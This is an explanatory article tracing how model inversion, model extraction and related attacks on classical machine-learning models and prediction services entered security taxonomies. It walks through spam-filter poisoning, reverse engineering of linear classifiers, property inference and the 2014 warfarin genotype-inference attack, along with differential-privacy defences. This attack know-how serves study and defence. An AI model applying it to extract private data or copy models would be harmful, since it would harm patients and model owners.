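# How model inversion, membership inference and model extraction entered the classification of attacks on machine learning

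## Models, prediction services and the terms of computer security

Adversarial machine learning is the part of computer security that deals with people who want to make a learning system fail or get something out of it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) wrote about it mainly through spam filters, virus detectors and network monitors, where the attacker has a plain aim, such as getting spam delivered. Early classifications of attacks dealt mostly with ways of making a model give wrong answers. Between 2014 and 2017, four papers described attackers who take information from a model's answers without changing them. These attacks work partly because of what a trained model is and partly because of how companies had begun to sell access to models.

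### Models, labels and confidence scores

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an answer. The description is a list of features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking habit. A categorical feature has a fixed set of possible values, and a continuous feature can take any value in a range. If the answer comes from a fixed list, such as "diabetic" and "not diabetic", the model is a classifier. The possible answers are its classes, and the one it returns is a class label. If the answer is a number, such as a drug dose, the model is a regression model.

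Nobody writes this function out by hand. A training algorithm takes a set of records, each with its features and its correct label, and looks for a function that reproduces the labels well. Usually the general form is settled beforehand and training only fills in the numbers, which are the model's parameters. In logistic regression, one of the simplest forms, the function for two possible answers is

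f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

where x is the list of features, w holds one weight for each feature, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and β is a constant. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a patient will be back within a month of discharge, using age in decades and the number of earlier admissions, and training has produced the weights 0.3 and 0.8 and a β of −4. For a seventy-year-old with two earlier admissions, the expression w·x + β comes to 2.1 + 1.6 − 4 = −0.3, and the formula gives 0.43. With a third earlier admission it gives 0.62.

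Those two numbers are confidence scores, which estimate how probable the answer "yes" is. A cut-off, commonly 0.5, turns them into the labels "no" and "yes". In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart describe a classifier as two functions, one that computes the confidences and a second that picks a label from them. A service can return the output of either function. The label shows only which side of the cut-off the patient fell on. The score also shows how far the patient was from the cut-off, and it shifts with every small change in the inputs, even when the label stays the same.

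A decision tree takes a case through a series of questions ("over 60?", "smoker?") until it reaches the end of a branch. If 89 of the 100 training records that reached the end of the same branch had the label "yes", the tree outputs "yes" with a confidence of 0.89, so the score is a statistic taken directly from the training data. A neural network chains together many simple functions, often with a very large number of parameters, and commonly outputs one score per class.

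Overfitting is a model's tendency to do better on its training records than on new records of the same kind. A decision tree, for example, can keep splitting until every training record sits alone at the end of its own branch. It then labels the whole training set correctly, including flukes and clerical errors, but does worse on patients outside that set. The usual rough measure of overfitting is the gap between the two accuracies, so a model that is right on 99% of its training records and 80% of new ones has a gap of 19 percentage points. Engineers have always disliked overfitting because it makes predictions worse. A separate problem is that the model behaves differently on the records of people in its training data.

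### What there is to protect, and from whom

Computer security has three traditional goals. Confidentiality means keeping information from those not entitled to it. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and nobody tampers with them unnoticed. Availability means the system works when its legitimate users need it.

A hospital might have a cloud company train a model on its patients' records and then let doctors query it to find new patients at risk of sepsis. Confidentiality fails if an outsider uses the model to work out a former patient's diagnosis. Integrity fails if someone alters a reading so that a very sick patient is rated low-risk. Availability fails if the model raises so many false alarms that staff stop looking at it. This last failure is peculiar to machine learning, since the servers may be running perfectly. Huang and colleagues define an availability attack on a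 learning system as one that causes so many errors that the system becomes effectively unusable, and an integrity attack as one that gets something harmful past the model as normal. They also list privacy violations, in which the attacker obtains information from the learner.

Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker, so security papers begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the threat model used by Fredrikson and colleagues, the attacker is a client of a prediction service who wants to learn something private and uses the service as its designers intended. The attacker can send any inputs and choose each one based on earlier answers. He also has whatever the service publishes about the model, such as its error rates and how common each feature value is, but he does not have the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues set aside dishonest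 providers and clients who break into the servers because those dangers were already known.

The same threat model distinguishes two levels of access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, he can download a description of the model, read its parameters or branches, and run it on his own computer as often as he likes. The distinction is less sharp than the names suggest, because a black-box model may return only a label or much more information.

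### Prediction services, 2010 to 2016

For most of the history of machine learning, outsiders had few chances to query someone else's model at will. That changed with machine learning as a service (MLaaS), in which cloud services train models on customers' data and answer prediction requests over the internet. Four of these services are relevant to the attacks.

The first of these services was the Google Prediction API, which Google announced on 19 May 2010 as a free preview for a limited number of developers (Agarwal and Breckenridge 2010, *BigQuery and Prediction API*). An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands through which one program uses another. Google opened the service to everyone a year later (Green, *Google Prediction API helps all apps to adapt and learn*). BigML, a start-up from Corvallis, Oregon, dates its founding to January 2011, its API to March 2012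 and its public launch to October 2012. Microsoft (2014) announced Azure Machine Learning in June 2014 and made it generally available the following February (Sirosh, *Announcing the General Availability of Azure Machine Learning*). Amazon (2015) launched Amazon Machine Learning on 9 April 2015, promising that developers would need no experience of machine learning.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the same basic arrangement at every provider. A customer uploaded a dataset, the provider trained a model on it, and the customer could then let other people query the model. BigML and Microsoft let the customer pick the type of model, while Google and Amazon chose it themselves. Google did not disclose which training algorithm it used. If the dataset contained records about people, those people had no part in the transaction.

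Some providers wanted a market in models. Green promised a gallery in which Google's users could sell access to theirs. BigML opened a marketplace in October 2012, and *World’s First Marketplace for Predictive Models* (josverwoerd, 2012), a post on the company's blog, explained the terms. Models were private by default. An owner could publish a model as a "White Box", which others could buy, inspect and use as their own, at a price from zero to $99.99, or higher by arrangement. Others could query a "Black Box" model but not view or copy it. Owners kept 70% of the sales. The raw data stayed private, and buyers of a dataset got only statistical summaries. A black-box owner's income depended on keeping the model secret from the people who queried it.

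The services differed on whether models could be downloaded. Tramèr and colleagues report that Google and Amazon offered only black-box access. BigML let a model's owner decide whether to allow downloads, and so did Microsoft, according to Fredrikson and colleagues.

Almost all of these services returned more than a label. The reply format in Google's *Prediction API . hostedmodels* has a field for the most likely label and a list of every class with its estimated probability. *Requesting Real-time Predictions*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives a sample reply with the label 0 and the score 0.47380468249320984. Doctors and shopkeepers don't need seventeen decimal places, but the developers presumably passed on whatever the computation produced, and in 2015 there was no obvious reason to round it. Amazon's service also accepted queries with some features left blank,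 though this could make its predictions less accurate. BigML supplied the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature in the training data, and Fredrikson and colleagues found these statistics on its public pages even for black-box models.

Queries were cheap:

- Google charged $10 a month for a project, according to Google's *Pricing and Terms of Service*. That covered the first 10,000 predictions, and each further 1,000 cost $0.50. The same $0.50 per 1,000 was the least that an owner could charge other users, as Tramèr and colleagues note.
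- At BigML, 1,000 queries used up at least 100 credits, worth between $0.10 and $5 depending on the user's subscription. Owners could ask for more.
- Amazon charged $0.0001 for a real-time prediction, or $0.10 per 1,000, in the launch prices that GeekWire reported. Time spent building a model cost 42 cents an hour.

Ten thousand queries to a model therefore cost about a dollar at Amazon, and Google's monthly fee covered them. Daily limits were hardly an obstacle either, since Google by default allowed two million predictions a day for a customer's own models, though it limited each user to 100 a day across its demonstration models.

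Three of the four services have since closed or stopped taking new customers. Google shut down the Prediction API on 30 April 2018 and directed its users to a successor, Cloud Machine Learning Engine. Amazon no longer updates its service or admits new users, and AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* points them to SageMaker AI. Microsoft announced in 2021 that the older version of its product would retire on 31 August 2024 (*Machine Learning Studio (classic) will retire on 31 August 2024*). BigML has stayed open. It counted 200,000 users in June 2024, and *2025*, its blog's review of that year (mariajesusbigml, 2025), described a platform that businesses and teachers still used.

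### Differential privacy

Differential privacy comes from the study of statistical databases, where researchers worried long before prediction services existed that answers to harmless-looking questions might expose individuals. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006. It limits how much one person's record can change what a computation reveals.

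Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that reads a dataset and puts out a result, which could be a count, a table or a trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, whichever of the two comes first, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

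The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much your record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0, the probability is the same with or without your record, so the result can carry no information about anyone. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5.

Suppose an attacker knows every other record in the dataset and thinks there is a 50% chance that yours is there too. After seeing the result, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure that it is if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the limit is 99.3%, which is a weak guarantee, although a real attacker may be much less certain.

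The protection comes from random noise. A hospital can publish the number of diabetics in its files by adding noise with a typical size of 1/ε, drawn from the Laplace distribution, because one record can change the true count by at most one. For a trained model, developers usually add the noise during training. The guarantee then holds however many queries anyone later sends to the model, since the answers depend on the records only through the model itself. In both cases, a smaller ε means more noise and a less accurate result.

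Differential privacy does not cover everything that people mean by privacy. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part. Differential privacy permits that inference because the study's result would have been much the same without any one participant.

The attacks of 2014 to 2017 are known by three names. In model inversion, the attacker uses a trained model to infer unknown inputs, either a person's sensitive attribute or a representative input for a class, such as an image of the face that goes with a name. In membership inference, the attacker infers whether a given record was in the model's training data. In model extraction, or model stealing, the attacker queries the model and uses its outputs to build a copy or close approximation of it.

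## How attacks were classified before 2014

Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published a classification of attacks on machine learning in 2006 and expanded it by 2010. In 2011 some of them, with new co-authors, added a privacy category. None of these versions contains the terms model inversion, membership inference or model extraction. The group mainly had filters and detectors in mind. A model of this kind protects something else, so the obvious ways to attack it are to get past it or to make its owner switch it off.

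### The three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks by three properties, which they called axes.

Influence describes whether the attacker interferes with training. In a causative attack, the attacker changes the training data and so changes the model. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and probes the finished model or studies it offline. Security violation describes the type of damage. An integrity violation lets something harmful through, while an availability violation makes the model useless. Specificity describes how narrow the attacker's goal is, from targeted attacks, which concern one or a few messages, to indiscriminate attacks, in which any success is enough.

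Each of the three axes has two options, which makes eight classes. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrated them with attacks on a spam filter. The table shows four, each of which can be targeted or indiscriminate.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless messages made of the words of a coming advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
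| **Exploratory** | Reword or disguise spam until the filter passes it | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

The last of these hardly involves the model at all, and the authors remarked that exploratory availability attacks on learning components were uncommon.

The group also tested some attacks. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain a very long list of words. When the victim's filter is next retrained with these emails as examples of spam, it raises the spam score of every word on the list. Legitimate mail uses the same words, so the filter starts to block it.

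Barreno and colleagues reported results for a filter trained on an inbox of about 1,000 messages, 1% of which were such emails. When the emails used a list of 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, the filter recognised only 47% of legitimate mail as legitimate, marked 24% as spam and was unsure about the rest. A filter trained on clean mail recognised 97% as legitimate.

This attack is causative because the emails change what the filter learns. It violates availability because a user who keeps losing real mail will turn the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements. It is indiscriminate because the attacker doesn't care which messages go missing. If he wants to block one particular email, such as a customer's order to a competitor, he can fill the attack messages with the words he expects that email to contain, and the attack becomes targeted.

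### Secrecy before the privacy category

None of the eight classes covers confidentiality, the other traditional goal of computer security. The group had considered it in 2006, when Barreno and colleagues warned that knowledge of the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a model accepts from those it rejects, might let an attacker "infer confidential information about the training set". One of their open problems was whether anyone could put a limit on the information a learner leaks. They were interested in leaks mostly because an attacker who knows the boundary knows which malicious inputs the model will accept.

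Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), went further and pointed out that an attacker might want the information inside a model for its own sake. His example was a hospital's spam filter, which is trained on the emails of medical staff and may therefore hold medical information in its internal state. He added that business secrets and regulatory compliance might also be at stake. He discussed this in only one paragraph, in a list of open problems, and kept to the same two violations.

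In discussing future research in the 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues similarly remarked that a spam filter's treatment of certain keywords might reveal who writes to its users, and about what. They wanted a way to measure such leaks, and noted that counting bits would not be enough, because a social security number and a postal code can both have nine digits, but exposing the social security number does far more harm.

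The formal part of the same article suggests why these remarks never became a class. The authors modelled an attack as a game between attacker and defender, which ends with a total cost:

Σ C(x, f(x), y)

The sum runs over the inputs x that the model receives after training, f(x) is the label it gives, y is the true label, and C is the cost of that combination. Every loss in this game comes from the labels. If someone sends ten thousand ordinary queries, gets a correct answer to each, and works out a patient's diagnosis from the answers, what he has learned adds nothing to the sum. The definition of exploratory attacks had also shifted toward misclassification. In 2006 their purpose was to discover information, but in the thesis and the 2010 article they "exploit misclassifications".

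### The privacy category of 2011

Huang and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the 2006 paper, added privacy as a third type of violation alongside integrity and availability, and acknowledged that the original classification had not captured it. They gave privacy its own section because they considered it different in kind from the other two. They also restored the search for information to the definition of exploratory attacks, this time explicitly mentioning the training data.

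The new violation, privacy, can occur with either kind of influence. In an exploratory privacy attack, an attacker probes a published statistic or model to learn about the training data. In a causative one, the attacker adds their own records to the training data to try to make the system reveal something about other people's records.

Most of the section surveys differential privacy, which sets a limit, ε, on how much one person's record can change what a computation reveals. Huang and colleagues described ways to train a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, under such a limit. Their own method adds noise to the weights after training, while another group's method disturbs the training calculation itself.

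They also cited a 2003 result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. If a database of n yes-or-no entries answers questions about sums of entries, and the noise in its answers grows more slowly than √n, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole database. This is an attack on confidentiality, but the result was a theoretical proof about databases, not about machine learning.

The one attack that the section sets out step by step is hypothetical. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training algorithm, that runs on a private dataset of n records. The attacker knows how M works, has unlimited computing power and knows every record except the last. He proceeds by brute force:

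1. For each possible value of the missing record, he adds that value to the records he knows and simulates M on the result. This tells him how M's outputs would be distributed if the candidate were the true one.
2. He queries the real M a number of times and estimates how its outputs are distributed.
3. He picks the candidate whose simulated distribution looks most like the real one.

If M used no randomness, a single output could be enough, because he would only have to find the candidate that reproduced it exactly. Noise makes the candidates hard to tell apart.

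Suppose an attacker knows that 40 of the other patients in a hospital's files have diabetes and wants to know whether the last patient does too. The hospital releases the total with Laplace noise of typical size 1/ε, so its answers scatter around 41 if the last patient has diabetes and around 40 otherwise. At ε = 5 the noise is typically 0.2, and an attacker who picks the nearer number is right about 96% of the time after one answer. At ε = 0.1 the noise is typically 10, and he is right 52% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Averaging a hundred answers raises this to only about 64%.

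Huang and colleagues explained that, in general, the attack will probably fail when ε is small enough, because the sampling error in step 2 is then larger than the differences between the candidates in step 1. An attacker with unlimited queries would eventually average out the noise, so the claim covers only a number of queries that grows more slowly than n. Huang and colleagues added that the protection holds even against an attacker who has chosen all the other records.

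Assuming that an attacker knows all records but one is useful in a proof, since a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone who knows less. The assumption reveals little about what a customer of a prediction service could find out. Each query in step 2 runs M again, so if M is a training algorithm, each answer is a newly trained model with new noise in it. But a prediction service trains a model once and then uses it to answer thousands of questions.

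In their experiments, Huang and colleagues corrupted SpamBayes and a network monitor. They reported no privacy experiment against a deployed model, although Google's Prediction API had been open to everyone for some months by then. A reader in 2011 could have learned that models might leak personal information, and how to prevent this with some loss of accuracy, but not whether any model in use leaked it.

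The category was also narrow, because Huang and colleagues defined it as harm to the secrecy or privacy "of the system's users". That definition works for a personal spam filter, whose user is also the person whose mail trained it, but it leaves out the patients whose records trained a hospital's model on a cloud service, since the users there are doctors. A second formulation in the same paper, about inferring confidential information "used in the learning process", does cover the patients.

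Neither wording covers the theft of a model. A competitor who copies a model may learn nothing about anyone's records. The copying isn't an integrity or availability violation either, because the original keeps working and nothing harmful gets past it.

### Reverse engineering as a way of getting spam through

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) described a method for copying some models. Their hypothetical spammer sends test messages to an account behind a filter and sees which ones arrive. (They called these tests "membership queries", an older term unrelated to membership inference.) The filter is a linear classifier, which blocks a message if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes.

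If the features can take any value in a range, the attacker can work out the weights. He changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the passed message, until the label flips. The feature that flipped it has a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change shows whether that weight is positive or negative. He adjusts this feature until the message lies almost exactly on the decision boundary, then changes it by one unit in the direction that lets the message pass. For every other feature, he measures how far it has to move to flip the label again, with a shorter distance indicating a larger weight.

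The same procedure works on the hospital model from the previous section. With a cut-off of 0.5, that model gives the label "yes" when 0.3 × age in decades + 0.8 × earlier admissions is more than 4. An eighty-year-old with two earlier admissions is exactly on the boundary, while a seventy-year-old reaches it at 2.375 admissions. An extra 0.375 admissions makes up for ten years of age, so one admission weighs 1/0.375 ≈ 2.67 times as much as a decade. This matches the ratio of the model's coefficients, 0.8/0.3. The formula accepts fractional admissions, even though no patient has them.

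The attacker has learned the ratio of the weights and one point on the decision boundary from labels alone, without confidence scores. These are enough to predict every label the model will give, so the attacker has, in effect, a copy of the classifier.

Lowd and Meek described a spammer who wants to get a message past the filter while weakening his sales pitch as little as possible. Once he knows the classifier's weights, he changes whichever feature has the most effect relative to the harm to his pitch. Lowd and Meek had little interest in the copy itself, and wrote that the adversary's goal is "not to perfectly model the classifier".

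The difference between copying and evading matters more for real spam filters, whose features mostly record whether a word is present or absent, with no values in between to search. Lowd and Meek proved that for such filters, even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means no known efficient method always works.

The spammer can still get his message through without knowing most of the filter's weights. He starts from a legitimate message and treats each difference from his ideal spam as a change to undo. He undoes changes one by one, or replaces two with a single new one, as long as the filter keeps passing the message. If all changes count equally, he ends up with at most twice the minimum number needed to pass the filter.

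Lowd and Meek tested the method in simulation on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labeled by their recipients. They ran it 1,000 times for each combination of a filter and one of three word lists. Depending on the combination, the attacker in the median run changed 10 to 34 words and sent 9,000 to 261,000 queries. More than half of the runs ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack couldn't start because the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label.

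In 2005, each of those queries required sending an email. At Amazon's 2015 price for predictions, 261,000 queries would have cost about $26.

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues classified the 2005 work on learning a spam filter's weights under exploratory integrity attacks, and a year later Huang and colleagues discussed it under evasion. This was reasonable, because the damage came from the spam and the spammer had no other use for the weights. Later research moved further away from copying the model. Huang and colleagues described newer algorithms of their own that search directly for a message the filter will pass, since evading a filter doesn't require learning the whole model. These algorithms work on a broader family of classifiers, and on linear ones the best of them needs fewer queries than the 2005 method.

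Lowd and Meek also glimpsed a use for reverse engineering other than evading filters. One of their questions for future work was when an adversary could reverse engineer a regression function, such as the one that sets car insurance rates. The obvious reason to reconstruct an insurer's pricing formula is to obtain the formula itself.

### Inferring what kind of data trained a model

*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) focused on commercial secrecy. It describes two hypothetical companies that sell speech recognition software built on the same published algorithms. If one product works better, the likely reason is better training data, and the rival would like to know what that data contained, for example whether most of the speakers were women or had strong accents.

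The attacker trains a model to detect whether another model's training set had a certain property. He assembles many training sets, some with the property and some without it, and trains a classifier on each with the algorithm that the target uses. He then converts the internal description of each classifier into a list of features and trains a "meta-classifier" on these lists to tell the two groups apart. Finally, he applies the meta-classifier to the internal description of the target.

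Ateniese and colleagues tried this on a speech recogniser from the open-source package VoxForge and on a classifier of internet traffic. They could determine the accent of the speakers in the recogniser's training data, and whether the classifier's training data had included a certain type of traffic.

The tests were easier than a real attack would be. The researchers looked only for yes-or-no properties and trained their target classifiers on strongly biased data. They conceded that nobody was likely to sell such classifiers. They did not test commercial products because they had no legal permission. The experiments therefore show that a trained model can carry traces of its training data as a whole, but not how faint a trace an attacker could still detect.

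This attack fits poorly into the 2011 classification. It is exploratory and takes confidential information from a model, but the victim is the vendor. Ateniese and colleagues stressed that they were not interested in privacy leaks or in protecting individual training records. They also reported that differential privacy gives no protection against their attack, because removing one speaker out of thousands does not change which accent most of them had.

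The attacker needs white-box access. Ateniese and colleagues considered this reasonable to assume because vendors often ship classifiers inside software or devices, from which a determined buyer can extract them. The assumption fails for a black-box service such as Google's Prediction API.

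## Inferring patients' genes from a warfarin dosing model, 2014

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) described the first attack called model inversion in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*. They showed that someone who knows a patient's warfarin dose and a few ordinary facts about the patient can use a dosing model to guess one of the patient's genes. Unlike the hypothetical attacker of 2011, who knew every record but one, this attacker has no patient records and only has to run the model and look at its outputs.

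Pharmacogenetics is the use of patients' genes to choose drugs and doses. Researchers in this field often publish models trained on patient records but keep the records private. Fredrikson and colleagues wanted to know how much someone could learn about patients from a published model alone.

### The drug and the dosing model

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat or a replaced heart valve. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. Doctors therefore start patients on a fixed dose and adjust it over weeks or months of clinic visits, using a blood test that measures how long blood takes to clot.

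Two genes account for much of the variation in dose. VKORC1 is involved in recycling vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting, and warfarin works by interfering with this recycling. At the position in this gene that dosing models use, each of a person's two copies has either an A or a G, so the genotype is A/A, A/G or G/G. The other gene, CYP2C9, affects how the body breaks the drug down and has six combinations of variants. An earlier study that Fredrikson and colleagues cite found that the two genes, together with age and height, explain 54% of the variation in dose.

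The model came from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which had collected patient records from 21 sites in nine countries. It is a linear regression, so the predicted dose is a weighted sum of the patient's features plus a constant. The consortium had found that this simple form did at least as well as more complicated ones. Fredrikson and colleagues dropped patients whose genotypes were missing, trained the model on 2,644 of those remaining and kept 853 for validation. The records were already public with the names removed, so the experiment exposed nobody. Fredrikson and colleagues used them as a substitute for similar collections that hospitals may not release.

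### What the attacker knows

Fredrikson and colleagues gave the attacker the following:

- the dosing model, which he can run on any input he likes;
- the patient's stable dose, meaning the dose at which the blood test settled in the desired range;
- how common each value of each feature is, including each genotype;
- the typical size of the model's errors;
- either the patient's age group, race, height and weight, or every feature except the genes.

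Most of this information is easy to get. Medical papers commonly report the frequencies and the error along with the model. The stable dose is harder to get, but a relative or an employer might know it.

The attack needs only black-box access, so the same procedure would work through a prediction service. The difference between black-box and full access hardly matters for the warfarin model, because anyone can read the coefficients of a published regression.

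### The algorithm

A doctor uses the model to get from genes to a dose, and the attacker wants to get from the dose back to the genes. He doesn't have to solve any equations for this, because there are few enough genotypes to try them all:

1. He writes down every version of the patient's record that agrees with what he knows. If only the VKORC1 genotype is missing, there are three versions.
2. He runs the model on each version and notes the predicted dose.
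3. He gives each version a weight, which is larger if its values are common in the population and if the predicted dose is close to the real one.
4. If other features are missing too, he adds up the weights of all versions that share a genotype.
5. He picks the genotype with the largest total.

When only the genotype g is missing, its weight is

weight(g) = p(g) × e^(−(y − f(v, g))² / 2σ²)

where p(g) is the share of the population with that genotype, y is the patient's stable dose, v stands for the features the attacker knows, f(v, g) is the dose the model predicts, and σ is the model's typical error. The second factor assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, as is usual with linear regression.

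Suppose a patient takes 22 mg a week and the model's typical error is 8 mg. The numbers are invented.

| Genotype | Share of population | Predicted dose | Fit to 22 mg | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/A | 0.3 | 20 mg | 0.97 | 0.291 | 52% |
| A/G | 0.4 | 30 mg | 0.61 | 0.243 | 44% |
| G/G | 0.3 | 40 mg | 0.08 | 0.024 | 4% |

Learning the dose changes the attacker's best guess from A/G, with a 40% chance of being right, to A/A, with a 52% chance. If the patient had been taking 24 mg, the best guess would have stayed A/G, because the better fit of A/A would no longer outweigh the greater frequency of A/G.

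The attack works better when the model is more accurate. If the typical error were 4 mg instead of 8, the probability of A/A would be 83%. If the genotype did not affect the predicted dose, all three genotypes would fit equally well and the attacker would learn nothing about which one the patient has.

Fredrikson and colleagues proved that no other method makes fewer errors on average, given only this information. The proof treats the features as independent. This is the least presumptuous assumption if the attacker knows only how common each value is, but real features are often related. If A/A were much more common in one ethnic group, an attacker who knew the patient's race should adjust the 0.3 in the table, but the algorithm doesn't.

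### How often the guesses were right

An attacker who always guessed the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right about 36% of the time. With the dosing model, Fredrikson and colleagues were right up to about 58% of the time, a gain of 22 percentage points. For comparison, they trained a model on the patient records solely to predict the genotype, and it was about 5 points more accurate than the attack. On a second measure, which gives rare genotypes more weight, the attack did slightly better than that model.

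For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the purpose-built model was right more often than always guessing the most common combination of variants, which about 75% of patients have. The formula suggests that the attack failed partly because one genotype is so common that the dose has to fit another far better before the guess changes.

Fredrikson and colleagues then compared the 2,644 patients in the training data with the 853 others. They guessed VKORC1 correctly about 3 points more often for the training patients, and CYP2C9 about 1.5 points more often. (Their introduction gives 4% for the VKORC1 gap, which is the difference on the second measure.) The gap persisted on average over 100 other divisions of the patients, so it wasn't an accident of the original division. They took this as a sign that the model leaks information about the training patients in particular.

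### Privacy against strokes and bleeding

Differential privacy was a natural defence to try, although hiding attributes is not its stated aim. Fredrikson and colleagues tested two methods. One produces a private regression model by adding noise to the function that the training algorithm minimises. The other adds noise to a table counting the patients with each combination of features, then generates artificial records from the table. They built 100 private versions with each method at each of five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100, and attacked them all.

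The private regression models resisted the attack when ε was 1 or less. At ε = 1, the guesses for VKORC1 were only about 5 points better than the baseline, and the difference between training patients and others had disappeared. The difference returned at ε = 5, and at ε = 20 the attack worked almost as well as on the ordinary model. The artificial records leaked more than the regression models at every ε, allowing VKORC1 to be guessed with up to 63% accuracy, presumably because the records preserve relations between the gene and all the other features, while a dosing model contains only what is useful for predicting the dose.

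Loss of accuracy, the usual measure of the damage from such noise, can misrepresent the harm to patients. A dosing error that is small on average can be dangerous for some patients, and a large one may do little harm if a doctor corrects it in time. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore simulated a clinical trial modelled on a real one. They drew patients from the 853 in the validation set and followed each for 90 simulated days under three regimes: the standard starting dose of 10 mg a day, a starting dose from the ordinary genetic model, and a starting dose from a private model. They used a physiological model to predict how each patient's blood would respond, and adjusted the dose at each simulated clinic visit according to the real trial's rules. They then used published statistics to convert the blood values into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

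None of the five values of ε offered both privacy and safety. At ε of 5 or less, the private models did worse than the standard dose, which uses no genetic information and so reveals none. The risk of death or other serious harm was up to 1.26 times the risk under current practice. The regimes differed only in the first week, so a few days of badly chosen doses were enough to raise the risk. At ε of 20 or more, there was some evidence that the private models were safer than the standard dose, but they gave almost no protection against the attack.

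The figure of 1.26 depends on a chain of models, and no real patients took part. It also applies to only two methods, and Fredrikson and colleagues thought better ones might follow. If none did, they suggested restricting access to the model. Doctors in 2014 could also have chosen not to use a genetic model, since randomised trials had not yet confirmed that genetic information improves warfarin treatment.

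### Leakage or ordinary inference

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, criticised the idea that model inversion is a privacy breach in a 2016 blog post titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". Shokri, Stronati and colleagues adopted the criticism in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and applied it to the warfarin study. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a 2025 course, still includes McSherry's post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning.

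According to this argument, the model has captured the scientific fact that people with certain VKORC1 genotypes need less warfarin. The fact also holds for patients who were never in the consortium's data, so an attacker can use it against them too. Choosing other patients or another training method would not have prevented this, because any working model has to work for patients outside its training data. Differential privacy permits inferences of this kind, such as inferring that a smoker has a higher risk of cancer. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter standard, under which nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful database can meet this standard.

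The 2014 results largely support the critics. If the attack gains 22 points on training patients and 3 fewer on others, then about 19 of the 22 points don't depend on whose records were in the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues can still point to the remaining 3, which a fact about the whole population can't explain. Shokri and colleagues accepted that this gap exists and attributed it to overfitting, but objected that an attacker can't use it, because measuring it requires already knowing which patients were in the training data.

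Two of the 2014 authors, Matthew Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, later came somewhat closer to the critics' position. In 2014 they had mainly compared an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), they and their co-authors instead measured how much better the attack works on patients in the training data than on the general population. They argued that the older comparison doesn't isolate the risk to the people in the data, because a model that has learned a general trend also helps the attacker.

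A simple case shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose there are two equally common genotypes, and the predicted doses for them differ by τ. The attacker picks the genotype whose prediction is closer to the real dose, and he is right with probability

Φ(τ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Let τ be 10 mg, and let the model's typical error be 8 mg on training patients and 9 mg on everyone else. The attacker is then right about 73% of the time for training patients and 71% for others, while a coin toss would give 50%. On the 2014 measure the model gives away 23 points, and on the later one about 2.

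Yeom and colleagues repeated the warfarin attack with 4,819 patients from the consortium's data. The attack had an advantage on training patients for both genes, and the advantage grew as the model overfitted more. They also tried a less direct attack on the same data, which fills in each possible genotype, tests whether the completed record looks like one the model was trained on, and picks the most common genotype among those that pass. This worked better than the original algorithm, so an attacker could gain more from the training data than the 3 points found in 2014. The original algorithm failed, however, when Yeom and colleagues used it to infer whether a Netflix user had rated a certain film.

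### Attackers who have records of their own

Neither measure covers an attacker who has some data but not the model. He could infer the missing genotype from patterns in other people's records. Statisticians call this imputation and have used it since the 1970s to fill gaps in surveys. The purpose-built model of 2014 worked in much the same way and was 5 points more accurate than the attack. Someone with a few thousand complete patient records would therefore have had little use for the dosing model. The attacker of 2014 had only the frequency of each value.

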